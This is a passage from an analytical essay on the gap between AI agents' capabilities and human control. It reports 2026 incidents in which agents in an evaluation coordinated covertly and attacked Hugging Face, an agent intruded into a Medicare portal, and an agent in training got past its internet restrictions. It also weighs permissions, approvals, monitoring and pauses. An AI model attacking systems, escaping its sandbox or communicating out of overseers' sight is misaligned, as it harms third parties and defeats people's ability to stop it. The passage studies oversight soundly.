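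Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this mismatch the "capability-control gap", defined as what AI systems can do minus the capacity of people, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale, but the number of requests that reviewers can handle gives a rough idea. If the agents doubled to 60,000 while the reviewers increased from 1,000 to 1,100, the share of requests the company checks would fall from 100 to 55 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. The unchecked requests might all be harmless, but the company would not know.

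### How long people took to notice

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI made this discovery a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

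The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At half a minute each, reading everything would have taken one person nearly 15 working weeks. But the agents were not supposed to be in contact at all, so an alarm triggered by the first message could have alerted someone without anyone having to read the rest.

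The other incident, an intrusion into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took longer to come to light. It happened on 18 June, but OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion. The last part of that delay had nothing to do with the speed or number of agents, because people at the company already knew about the intrusion. During that time, OpenAI gave the government no warning that it should investigate.

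In both cases people presumably had the authority to stop the agents, but they couldn't use it without knowing there was something to stop.

### What each remedy keeps and what it costs

A company can give each agent access only to what its task requires. An agent that repairs software might be able to edit a copy of the code but not publish it, send messages or use the internet. Like the limits that a commander sets before launching a weapon, these permissions work when nobody is watching, so they can cover 30,000 agents as well as 30. People keep control over how much harm an agent can do, though not over what it does within its limits. But the restrictions make agents less useful, and somebody has to work out the right permissions for each kind of task. The limits also have to hold, and they failed to contain the supposedly isolated agents that attacked Hugging Face.

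**Approval for consequential acts.** If only one request in 50 concerned something serious or hard to undo, such as deleting records or paying a supplier, people would need to review only 600 of the 30,000 hourly requests. Twenty reviewers could spend two minutes on each, and 200 could spend 20 minutes. People would keep real judgement over the most important decisions, but agents would sometimes have to wait for an answer. Someone must also decide beforehand which acts are consequential, and a series of steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. If software sorted the requests and missed one consequential act in a hundred, six an hour would go ahead without review.

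**Automated monitoring** uses software to read everything and alert a person when something looks wrong. Suppose the agents take 30,000 actions an hour, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would get about 309 alerts an hour. At two minutes each, 11 people could handle them, whereas checking every action would take 1,000. However, only about one alert in 34 would be real, and reviewers who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss them. The monitor would also miss one harmful action an hour, and some alerts might arrive only after the harm was done. Monitoring restores people's ability to notice problems, but it makes them depend on another system whose mistakes they may not see.

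Running fewer agents, or making them wait, gives people time to intervene. With 100 reviewers and the same assumptions as before, the company could run 3,000 agents instead of 30,000. It would lose nine-tenths of the work it wanted from them, and a competitor might not slow down. In missile defence, people can also die because of a delay. But Balis and O'Neill's argument about speed is much weaker for a list like Lavender's, because the army reportedly tended to bomb people at home, and an army can usually take half an hour to find out who a person at home is.

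**Suspension** is the bluntest remedy still available to people who cannot supervise a system. OpenAI used it twice in 2026. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

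Training resumed, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much wider pause, covering its other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that the 20 September incident had prompted the wider pause, while the Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It does not appear to have announced an end to the pause by early October.

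These pauses preserved the most basic form of control, the ability to stop, and gave staff time to look for causes and improve safeguards. But they could not undo the attack on Hugging Face, and the August pause did not prevent the incident in September. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its main products, which a company under competitive pressure will not do lightly or often. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume, though outside evaluators could test that judgement.

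Of these remedies, narrow permissions should probably come first, because only they work without someone noticing a problem or answering a request. Monitoring can then show where the permissions have failed, and reviewers can save their time for irreversible actions. A company that cannot say what its agents did last week should suspend them until it can.

### The moral crumple zone

Without such measures, a company can still appoint a reviewer and say that a human is in control. If something then goes wrong, people will probably ask why she approved it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed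 and managed it.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because a worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in part of the cooling system. They inferred from the level in another tank that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

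Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission recognised wider problems at the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that they acted on false information from a badly designed control room, in a plant whose managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters and told workers to cut corners on tests. Blaming the operators drew attention away from everyone else who influenced what happened.

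A crumple zone is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, because people do find someone to blame, but it is the wrong person or only one of several. The two can also occur together, because an organisation that fears a gap has a reason to blame whoever is nearest. Elish sees the same danger for the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash.

An officer who approves a bombing after 20 seconds can still be blamed, because he knows he has not examined the evidence. That does not excuse the people who gave him the list and told him he need not check it. A reviewer of AI agents may have even less control, since a decision that looks harmless on her screen could be one step in something harmful that she never sees.

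Companies should record how many requests each reviewer handles, as well as her name. An investigator who finds that a reviewer approved 2,400 requests in an eight-hour shift can work out that the reviewer had an average of 12 seconds for each, and should then ask who set that workload.
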